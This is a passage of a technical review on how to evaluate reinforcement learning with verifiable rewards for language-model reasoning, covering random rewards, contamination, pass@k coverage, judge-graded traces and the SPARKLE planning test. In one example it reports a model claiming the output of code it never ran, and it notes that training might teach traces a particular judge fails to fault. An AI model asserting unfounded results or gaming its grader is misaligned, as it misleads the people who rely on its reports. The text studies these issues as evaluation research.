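With the Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, rewards for random or wrong answers nearly always failed to help and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that trains on the model's own majority vote, also worked consistently on Qwen models but often not on others. A study that used only Qwen2.5-Math could therefore credit its new reward with a gain that almost any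 reward would have produced.

Random rewards can train a model, even though their random pushes up and down on each token should cancel. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which sets a band of 20% on either side of a token's probability before the update. If the random pushes carry the probability out of the band, clipping removes those that would take it further and leaves those that bring it back. In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and the rule pulls it back from either end. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule only ever pulls it upwards. Tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely, whatever the reward. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

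Reinforcing a model's common habits helps if those habits are good ones. Before training, 60.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions with Python code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from ordinary RLVR. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When answers containing the word "python" earned no reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B but the reward for correct answers still worked, so ordinary RLVR does more than promote code.

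### Whether memorised answers explain the gains from random rewards

Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500, and that training with random rewards made it recall the answers more readily. To test this, they randomly generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which no pretraining data could have contained. They trained the model separately on 700 expressions of 5 steps and 700 of 10 steps, and kept another 300 of each for validation. The model rarely matched the long decimal answers exactly, so the correct reward depended on how close it came. With this reward the model improved steadily, and its average reward passed the best that the starting model had achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought marginal gains at most, while rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

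They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on Qwen. The result fits that explanation, but unlike MATH-500, the new problems are pure arithmetic, which gives a model less choice of method than word problems do. There may have been no good habit for random rewards to strengthen, in which case Shao and colleagues' account predicts the same failure. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that only recited answers could not do. When they retold the problems as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised ways of solving problems with familiar wording as well as particular answers.

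New contest problems provide a more direct check for contamination. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the 2025 contest is also harder, and scores on only 30 problems are noisy.

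Later work has not settled how much each explanation contributes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices among tokens. It also reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not address the audit's doubts, which were about test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation and claims to locate the shortcut in particular layers of the model. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation and add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". Supporters of both explanations agree that a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence of better reasoning.

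### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

The controls so far don't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary. A simpler method is to sample solutions from the starting model, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. This uses the same checking program and still trains the model on its own solutions, but it leaves out GRPO's penalty for wrong samples. If the researcher does it only once, it also leaves out GRPO's repeated cycles of sampling and training.

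A researcher can estimate in advance what such selection would do to a behaviour, because the model will move towards the rate at which the behaviour occurs in correct samples. With Shao and colleagues' starting figures for code, that rate is

$$P(\text{code} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.609}{0.494} \approx 0.80.$$

If the accuracies with and without code stayed the same, a second round would raise the share to about 90%. Selecting correct solutions could therefore explain the early rise in code use during ordinary RLVR. It does not explain the later fall to 47%, which came as the model grew more accurate without code. The estimate assumes that the training problems resemble MATH-500 and that the model imitates the selected samples perfectly.

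The solutions must come from the starting model. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning on worked solutions from a dataset made their model worse, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces can add knowledge that the starting model lacked. Models fine-tuned on solutions from other sources are still useful for checking whether a side effect is peculiar to reinforcement learning. In a factual test by Wu, Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered. A 14B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Accuracy did not improve on the questions all three attempted. Models with either kind of training thus answered more questions, which would look like greater knowledge on a test that ignores wrong answers.

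The other comparison leaves the starting model unchanged and samples from it differently. A low temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, sharpens the probabilities of whole answers by raising them to the fourth power, the same power that Zhang and colleagues used. The difference matters when an early choice leads to many answers that are each less probable. Suppose that one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.40, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 0.20 each. If the exponent is 2 instead of 4, a low temperature gives the openings weights of $0.40^2 = 0.16$ and $0.60^2 = 0.36$, which favours the second. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.16 and $3 \times 0.20^2 = 0.12$, which favours the first, the one that leads to the most probable answer.

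No one can compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so the method approximates them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The method then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses between the old and new versions by a rule that favours the more probable text. It does this ten times before the model writes the next block. It never checks whether an answer is correct. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

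| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 57.3 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 | 53.7 |

In Karan and Du's experiments, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and did better than GRPO on programming, which the GRPO training did not include. Zhang and colleagues had gained only 2 to 4 points on MATH-500. The baselines may explain much of the difference between the two results, since sampling at a low temperature is enough to produce about three-quarters of Karan and Du's gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

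Power sampling's largest margin over GRPO arose partly because GRPO made the model worse. On HumanEval, a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, scored 21.3% before GRPO training and 13.4% after it, compared with 73.2% for power sampling. Contamination also affects the comparison on MATH-500, because a model gives high probability to solutions it has memorised. Equal scores also do not show that the two methods solve the same problems in the same way. The results do show that a gain of 20 points or more on MATH-500 can come from reweighting answers that the starting model already produces, though power sampling uses about nine times as many tokens per answer.

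### The controls and their costs

Each control in the table excludes its alternative explanation only if the change persists when the researcher applies it.

| Control | Alternative explanation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning | Earlier fine-tuning caused the change | None if the developers release it |
| Later checkpoint chosen by a fixed rule | The best of many noisy scores looked like progress | A validation set |
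| Several training runs | One run drifted by chance | A full training run each |
| Best prompt for each model, unreadable answers counted | The model learned the template or answer format | A few extra test runs and some marking by hand |
| Ample token limit, tuned temperature, equal attempts | Shorter answers, fewer random slips or extra tries raised the score | About 90 GPU-hours per model for six test sets |
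| Partial-prompt audit and new problems | The model recalled the test | Short test runs, but few new problems exist |
| Random and format-only rewards | Any training would have helped | A full training run per reward |
| A second model family | The effect depends on one family's pretraining | All training and testing again |
| Fine-tuning on the starting model's correct samples | Imitating its own correct solutions is enough | Sampling and a short training run |
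| Low-temperature and power sampling | Reweighting existing answers is enough | Almost nothing for low temperature, nine times the tokens for power sampling |

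## Measuring what the model can solve with repeated sampling

A tester can check whether RLVR has added an ability or only sharpened the model by giving the starting model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and a model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once within a large, stated number of attempts. The starting model should catch up in pass@k as k grows if training only made existing solutions more frequent, whereas if training added an ability, the RL-trained model should keep solving problems that the starting model never solves.

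### How to estimate pass@k

If a tester drew exactly k samples per problem, each problem would contribute only a yes or a no, and the result would be noisy. Yue and colleagues use a better estimator, which comes from research on code generation. The tester draws $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ include at least one correct one. For a single problem,

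$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong samples. The tester then averages over all problems. If 2 samples out of 10 are correct, 56 of the 252 possible selections of five contain no correct sample, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, the usual estimate of pass@1. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and calculate $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$, but that method gives too low a figure on average.

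Suppose that a test has two problems. The starting model solves one with probability 0.30 and the other with probability 0.02. After RLVR, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0. With one attempt per problem, the starting model averages 0.16 and the RL-trained model 0.45. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both:

$$\frac{(1-0.70^{256}) + (1-0.98^{256})}{2} \approx 0.997.$$

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy, but the model can no longer solve one of the two problems. The share of problems it solves therefore can't exceed 0.5, however many attempts it gets, and the starting model overtakes it at the seventh attempt.

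A finite number of attempts cannot establish that a model's chance of solving a problem is exactly 0. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper limit, roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in a run of 256.

### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six test sets that range from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. Both models in each pair used the same prompt, which had no worked examples, and the same temperature and token limit. Each model had 128 attempts at each problem on the easier sets and up to 1,024 on the harder ones.

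The RL-trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B, two models known for their AIME results, began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The pattern was the same on programming and diagram problems.

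An average can hide which problems a model gained or lost through training, so Yue and colleagues also list the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RLVR it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. On part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23. The RL-trained model failed on four of those and solved one new problem, for a total of 20.

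They then followed one GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, with another 821 kept for testing. The table gives percentages.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

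By step 150, the model's accuracy had more than doubled, but its coverage of the test problems had changed by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. When Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with five other algorithms, three of the five finished level with the starting model's coverage or slightly above it. Coverage clearly fell only after that step. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Its accuracy on them was still rising fast, while its accuracy on the test problems had almost stopped rising. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

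Another possible cause is that an RL-trained model varies its answers less. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its choice of tokens was as random as the starting model's. This improved its results slightly, but the starting model still did better.

They also claim that the reasoning paths of the RL-trained model already exist in the starting model. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. On two AIME problems, the starting model assigned the RL-trained model's solutions a perplexity as low as that of its own more typical solutions. This is weak support. It covers only two problems, and low perplexity doesn't rule out that a solution depends on one idea the starting model would almost never have. If that idea takes a single token with a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution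 by only 1.4%.

The coverage test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues applied it to a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and at every k that model had much higher coverage than the one it started from.

### Lucky answers at large k

A program that guessed uniformly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

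$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64.$$

A model that guessed uniformly would "cover" about 19 of 30 problems without doing any mathematics. No model guesses uniformly, but one that spreads its wrong answers widely will hit more correct ones by luck than one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. RLVR makes final answers less varied. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured this over 32 responses per question. DAPO-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%, and the entropy of its final answers, which is higher when they are more spread out, fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Part of the fall reflects the increase in correct answers. But if wrong answers also become less varied, the starting model will get more lucky hits at large k, where Yue and colleagues found that it had wider coverage.

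Yue and colleagues checked for guessing in three ways. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is nearly impossible to get right by luck. For AIME 2024, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer without any reasoning and removed the problems it got right at least once but in under 5% of attempts. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same as for the full set. Finally, they read every trace with a correct answer on the hardest problems, which they defined as those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The table counts the problems for which they found at least one sound trace.

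| Test set | Starting model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with diagrams | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, though the AIME row covers only a handful of problems. Judging whether a trace's reasoning is sound is also difficult. One of the two AIME traces that Yue and colleagues print as correct answers a question about how many of a fictional town's 900 residents own all four listed objects. The model finds the right formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 2 × 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one number from the other, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether this trace passes depends on whether the grader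 requires correct arithmetic as well as a correct method.

### Requiring a sound trace as well

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It has the same estimator, but $c$ counts only the samples in which both the answer and the trace are correct. There were too many traces to read by hand, so a judge model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded each one several times. The researchers used three rules for accepting a trace, which required at least one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. They also read cases in which a model had occasional correct answers but no accepted trace, and agreed with the judge about the errors.

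They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B. With ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model, as Yue and colleagues had reported. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the starting model cannot have seen in training. On two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the starting model also found sound solutions once it had enough attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

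The judge's errors affect the two models differently. If the starting model writes one sound solution to a problem in 1,024 attempts, the RL-trained model writes 300, and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound traces, the problem has a 30% chance of dropping out of the starting model's coverage and practically no chance of dropping out of the RL-trained model's. Wrong acceptances can instead raise the starting model's coverage. If it reaches the right answer by luck in 10 attempts and the judge passes 5% of flawed traces, the problem has a 40% chance of being counted as solved. The three voting rules and the reading by hand limit both errors but do not remove them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean that RLVR taught the model to write traces in which this particular judge finds no fault.

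They also offer a mathematical reason to expect better traces from a reward that depends only on the answer. Let a sound trace lead to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$ and a flawed one with a lower probability $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of traces that are sound. In a large GRPO group the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

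where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, a sound trace receives about +1.00 on average and a flawed one −0.43, so training favours sound traces. The argument covers only the training problems, and it holds just as well if every sound trace was already within the starting model's reach. It therefore explains an increase in sound reasoning without showing that coverage grew.

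Training also does less to encourage sound reasoning once the model answers reliably. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and examined training problems that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge still found fault with about 30% of the correct solutions to a typical problem in this set. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is correct, so further training on the same problems would not correct those traces.

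### Evidence for wider coverage

The best-known claim that RLVR can extend coverage comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues. They trained R1-Distill 1.5B with RL for more than 2,000 steps on several kinds of task, including logic puzzles, and released the result as Nemotron-Research-Reasoning. On some puzzles, the starting model found no solution however often they sampled it, but the trained model came close to a perfect score.

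Wu, Xuan and colleagues, including four of *ProRL*'s eight authors, later retested this model. The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. The RL-trained model had practised on problems from that collection, so its answers usually had the form that the checking program expects. The starting model often gave usable answers in another form, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters or a factorisation with exponents. The researchers clarified the instructions, made the program accept such variants and allowed up to 16,384 attempts.

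Under these conditions, both models reached full coverage on nine of the puzzle types shown. On a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, RLVR had raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved everything with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, including a planning puzzle called boxnet and colouring graphs with 20 points, the RL-trained model kept a lead up to the largest number of attempts shown, though the starting model's coverage also rose with more attempts. The retest therefore confirms an advantage for the RL-trained model on these three at a large sampling budget, but it does not support the idea that the starting model had no chance of solving them.

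Programming would be a good test of such gains, since lucky guesses are rare. Wen and colleagues gave a distilled 7B model and an RL-trained version of it, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, up to 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model had clearly better coverage on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1, which another team trained from the same distilled model, also kept a lead on version 6. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the same models with 2,048 attempts and found no such lead. On version 6, coverage was 64.1% for the distilled model, 63.4% for AceReason-Nemotron and 62.6% for Skywork-OR1. The extra attempts might have closed a small gap, and the two teams may have used different prompts, token limits or subsets of problems. Until someone finds out why the results differ, they are not firm evidence for either side.

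A method that adds outside help produced a larger expansion. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first made some of these problems solvable. They counted how many attempts the model needed for each training problem, up to 256. They then chose 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked traces for these 20. Next, they ran GRPO on a range of problems matched to the model's current level. They did this three times.

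Across five models and three test sets, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The reported figures also imply that the trained models failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

Two problems limit what this comparison shows about reinforcement learning. Neither the starting models nor the ordinary RLVR models had seen the teacher's traces, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those traces from that of GRPO. Some of the starting scores are also implausibly low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts at 9.2% on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues measured 36.8%. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to grade contest solutions, scores 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A tight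 token limit or a problem with extracting the answers may have hidden much of what these models could do, and training could then have recovered it.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues extended the problem-by-problem comparison to thousands of questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. For most models, they allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in the other subjects. They counted a problem as gained if only the RL-trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did.

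| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only, 256 attempts | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If two identical models each solve a problem once in $n$ attempts on average, a test with $n$ attempts per model has a 23% chance of showing the problem as gained and a 23% chance of showing it as lost. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so a large imbalance suggests a real difference in coverage. The imbalance is far too large to be chance for both versions of ProRL and for Skywork-OR1. For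 Phi-4 and OLMo-2, however, a split at least as uneven would be fairly common between models with equal coverage.

Guessing is a more serious concern for the mathematics results. With 8,192 attempts, uniform random guessing would find the answer to almost every AIME problem, so the starting model's lead over ProRL's first version on AIME 2024 (93.3% to 83.3%) is poor evidence of ability. Programming problems avoid this concern, and across three sets of them ProRL's first version gained 16 problems and lost 37, so real losses probably outnumber gains for this model.

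Reinforcement learning can reduce the share of questions a model solves with many attempts, even when it greatly improves accuracy on a single attempt. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. ProRL gained almost nothing from the extra attempts, which suggests that it either solved a given question reliably or kept failing in much the same way.

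### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from the number of attempts. Graph colouring looks like a new ability when the model gets one attempt, but like the sharpening of an existing one when it gets 2,048. More of the conflict comes from what counts as a solution, since Wen and colleagues' AIME result reverses when lucky answers are accepted.

Gains also depend on the type of task. Of the 48 problems that ProRL's second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. Most starting models were already familiar with contest mathematics, so they usually found a solution when given many attempts. The puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead require getting several operations right at once, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues suggest that training made the model better at combining steps it could already do some of the time. Tasks built from known component skills can test that idea directly.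 However, the same model also lost 113 problems outside mathematics, so the type of task helps to predict where gains will appear but not whether they will outweigh the losses.

According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* attributed earlier negative results to researchers training on a single field and stopping too soon. Measurements taken during training don't support the claim that they stopped too soon. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage fell further as training went on. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw the same when they trained R1-Distill 1.5B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, by step 30 the model could solve 13 that it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve 22 that it could before. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61. However, both runs were much shorter than ProRL's and used less varied tasks. ProRL also penalised drift from a reference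 copy of the model and replaced that copy from time to time. A drift penalty alone probably doesn't explain its gains, because coverage at 128 attempts became much worse when Yue and colleagues added one. *ProRL* changed the training length, the variety of tasks and the algorithm together, so we can't tell from its result which of them widened coverage.

Starting models differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Phi-4's starting model already solved most of the questions, so training could add little. OLMo-2, a much weaker model, had more room to improve, and about 10% of the problems it solved after training were ones it had not solved before.

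The largest gains in coverage came from solutions that the model had not written itself, such as the teacher's traces in Cai and colleagues' method and those behind the distilled model in Yue and colleagues' test. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. With 256 attempts at each olympiad problem, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. RLVR as usually practised probably mostly concentrates a model on solutions it can already find, with uncommon exceptions on tasks where it can learn to combine steps.

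Even an undisputed gain in coverage does not show which behaviour changed. A model that begins to solve 20-point graph colourings within 1,000 attempts might have learned to choose a better order for the points, to make fewer slips when comparing neighbours, or to notice a clash and go back. Any of these could produce the same pass@k curve.

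## Separating planning, execution and knowledge by supplying or grading each part

To find out which part of problem solving improved, a tester can supply one part of a solution, such as a plan, and measure how much the score changes. A good plan should help a lot if the model fails because it can't find one, but much less if it fails through calculation errors. The tester can also let the model work alone and grade the parts of its trace separately. Either method adds information that a single score lacks, since a model that is weak at planning can get the same score as one that is weak at execution.

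### Supplying part of the solution

Wang and colleagues built a test of the first kind, SPARKLE, from 2,564 problems in AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500, GSM8K and OlympiadBench. They annotated each problem with the facts and theorems that the solution needs, a plan that lists the main steps without the working, and a chain of smaller questions that leads to the answer.

The task in one problem is to find the whole number $n$ that satisfies $133^5 + 110^5 + 84^5 + 27^5 = n^5$. Its six-step plan includes finding the remainders when $n$ is divided by 2, 3 and 5, combining them, estimating an upper bound and testing the remaining candidates. The knowledge entry contains Fermat's little theorem and the Chinese remainder theorem. The first of five subproblems is to find the remainders of $n^5$, and the last is to find $n$ itself, which is 144.

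A language model with web access, such as GPT-4.1, wrote these additions from each problem's reference solution. A second model checked them for correctness, coherence, completeness and usefulness for teaching, and the first model rewrote any that failed. Graduate students with advanced mathematical training then reviewed the results, which matters because GPT-4.1 could also serve as the checker and might overlook its own mistakes. The plans are model-written summaries of reference solutions, although Wang and colleagues call them "human-crafted" in the published abstract.

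The researchers tested two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first was trained with GRPO on 40,000 problems. The second was trained further on 5,700 problems that the first had failed to solve in 20 attempts. For these problems, the researchers split each reference solution into four pieces and included between none and all of them in the prompt. This further training raised the score on AIME 2024 from 46.7% to 50.4%, whereas training on the same problems without the partial solutions lowered it to 41.7%.

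### The difference between two changes

Supplied knowledge lowered the starting model's average score over the five test sets by 5.4 points. It raised the first RL-trained model's average by 4.3 points and the second's by 4.2. To measure how much training changed the response to the knowledge, a tester subtracts one change from the other. If $S$ is the starting model's score and $R$ is the RL-trained model's,

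$$D = (R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}) - (S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}).$$

For the first RL-trained model, $D = 4.3 - (-5.4) = 9.7$ points. This is a difference in differences, so the RL-trained model's higher score without help cancels out.

More than half of the 9.7 points come from the starting model getting worse. Wang and colleagues see this decline as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in the model's ability to use outside information. A simpler explanation is that the model handles longer prompts badly. The test used the same template as the reinforcement learning, with the knowledge inserted after the question, so only the RL-trained models had practised with most of the prompt. The starting model also scored 42.5% on GSM8K's school arithmetic, slightly less than its 44.0% on the much harder MATH-500, so it was probably failing many questions for reasons unrelated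 to mathematics. In the blog post on spurious prompts, an irrelevant prompt alone changed this model's MATH-500 score more than three times as much as the supplied knowledge did here.

The missing control is irrelevant text of equal length, such as the theorems for a different problem, introduced in the same words. The second row of this table shows invented results for such a control.

| Change in score, in points | Starting model | RL-trained model | Difference |
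|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | −5.4 | +4.3 | 9.7 |
| Irrelevant text (invented) | −10.0 | −1.0 | 9.0 |
| Relevant minus irrelevant | +4.6 | +5.3 | 0.7 |

With these results, both models would benefit about equally from the facts, and training would mainly have reduced how much a longer prompt lowers the model's score. If the irrelevant text changed neither score, the whole 9.7 points would come from better use of the knowledge.

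Wang and colleagues also compared a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with SimpleRL-Zoo, an RL-trained version of it. The RL-trained model averaged 63.0% alone, 64.2% with a plan and 69.8% with knowledge. The starting model also improved with either kind of help, so not all models get worse with help before reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the model's larger size helped, and they warn that starting models' scores vary a lot with the wording of the prompt.

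When both models improve, the size of $D$ also depends on the scale. A rise from 30% to 35% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both 5 points, but the second halves the number of errors. But in the 7B result, one model got worse and the other got better, so $D$ is positive on any reasonable scale.

The RL-trained models' own gains are stronger evidence than the 9.7 points, because a longer prompt would be more likely to hurt these models than to help them. Practice at using partial solutions in the prompt does not explain the improvement, since the second RL-trained model had that practice and gained no more from the knowledge than the first. Both models apparently still lacked some of the facts or failed to recall them.

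The knowledge entries may also give away the method. For example, saying that the problem about fifth powers needs the Chinese remainder theorem reveals much of the plan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the three additions overlap. They also found that knowledge helped the RL-trained models more as problems got harder, but this would happen whether the models needed the facts or the hint. A tester could separate these explanations by mixing the necessary theorems with others from the same field, so that the list no longer reveals which method to use.

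### Why a correct plan can lower the score

Supplying a plan lowered the starting model's score on every test set except GSM8K. The RL-trained models stayed level or improved slightly, except on AIME 2024, where both declined, the second from 50.4% to 47.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to form and follow strategies that suit it more than its ability to carry out other people's plans.

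The AIME result is too small to support this. With eight samples for each of 30 problems, the number of correct answers fell from 121 to 115 out of 240, or 2.5 points. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling noise alone gives the difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. The starting model's decline on four test sets is harder to dismiss as noise, but it needs the same control for irrelevant text.

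Wang and colleagues illustrate the harm with an AIME problem about a game. Two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the starting sizes up to 2,024 that let the second player force a win. The supplied plan was to work out small cases, find the pattern and count. The second RL-trained model followed this correct plan but made an error in execution. It found that 5 is such a size, yet counted only the numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it left out the multiples of 5 and answered 405 instead of 809.

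Without the plan, the same model wrote a short Python program, which it could not run, and stated that the program's output was 809. The trace contains no calculation that leads to 809. The model may have worked out the pattern without writing it down, or it may have memorised the answer, since the contamination audit found signs that its starting model had seen AIME 2024 problems. This example is therefore weak evidence that the model's own plans are better.

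Supplying a plan can also improve the model's arithmetic. In a GSM8K problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Without a plan, the starting model calculated 16 − 3 − 4 as 12. With a plan to subtract the eggs she used, it added 3 and 4, subtracted 7 from 16, and reached the correct answer of $18. The plan split one calculation into two easier ones, so a gain from a supplied plan doesn't prove that the model lacked one.

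### What it means to fail the subproblems

In the third part of SPARKLE, the model answers the subproblems one at a time. For each one, it receives the original problem and the correct answers to the earlier subproblems, so a mistake does not carry over. The model succeeds on a problem only if it answers every subproblem correctly.

On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 16.7% of the original problems, but it solved all the subproblems for only 3.3% of the problems. The second RL-trained model solved 50.4% of the original problems and all the subproblems for 17.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL-trained models can solve the original problems but fail on the decomposed ones.

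An all-correct rule produces low scores even for a competent model. If a problem has $K$ subproblems and the model answers each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability $q^K$. With five subproblems at 80% each, that is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

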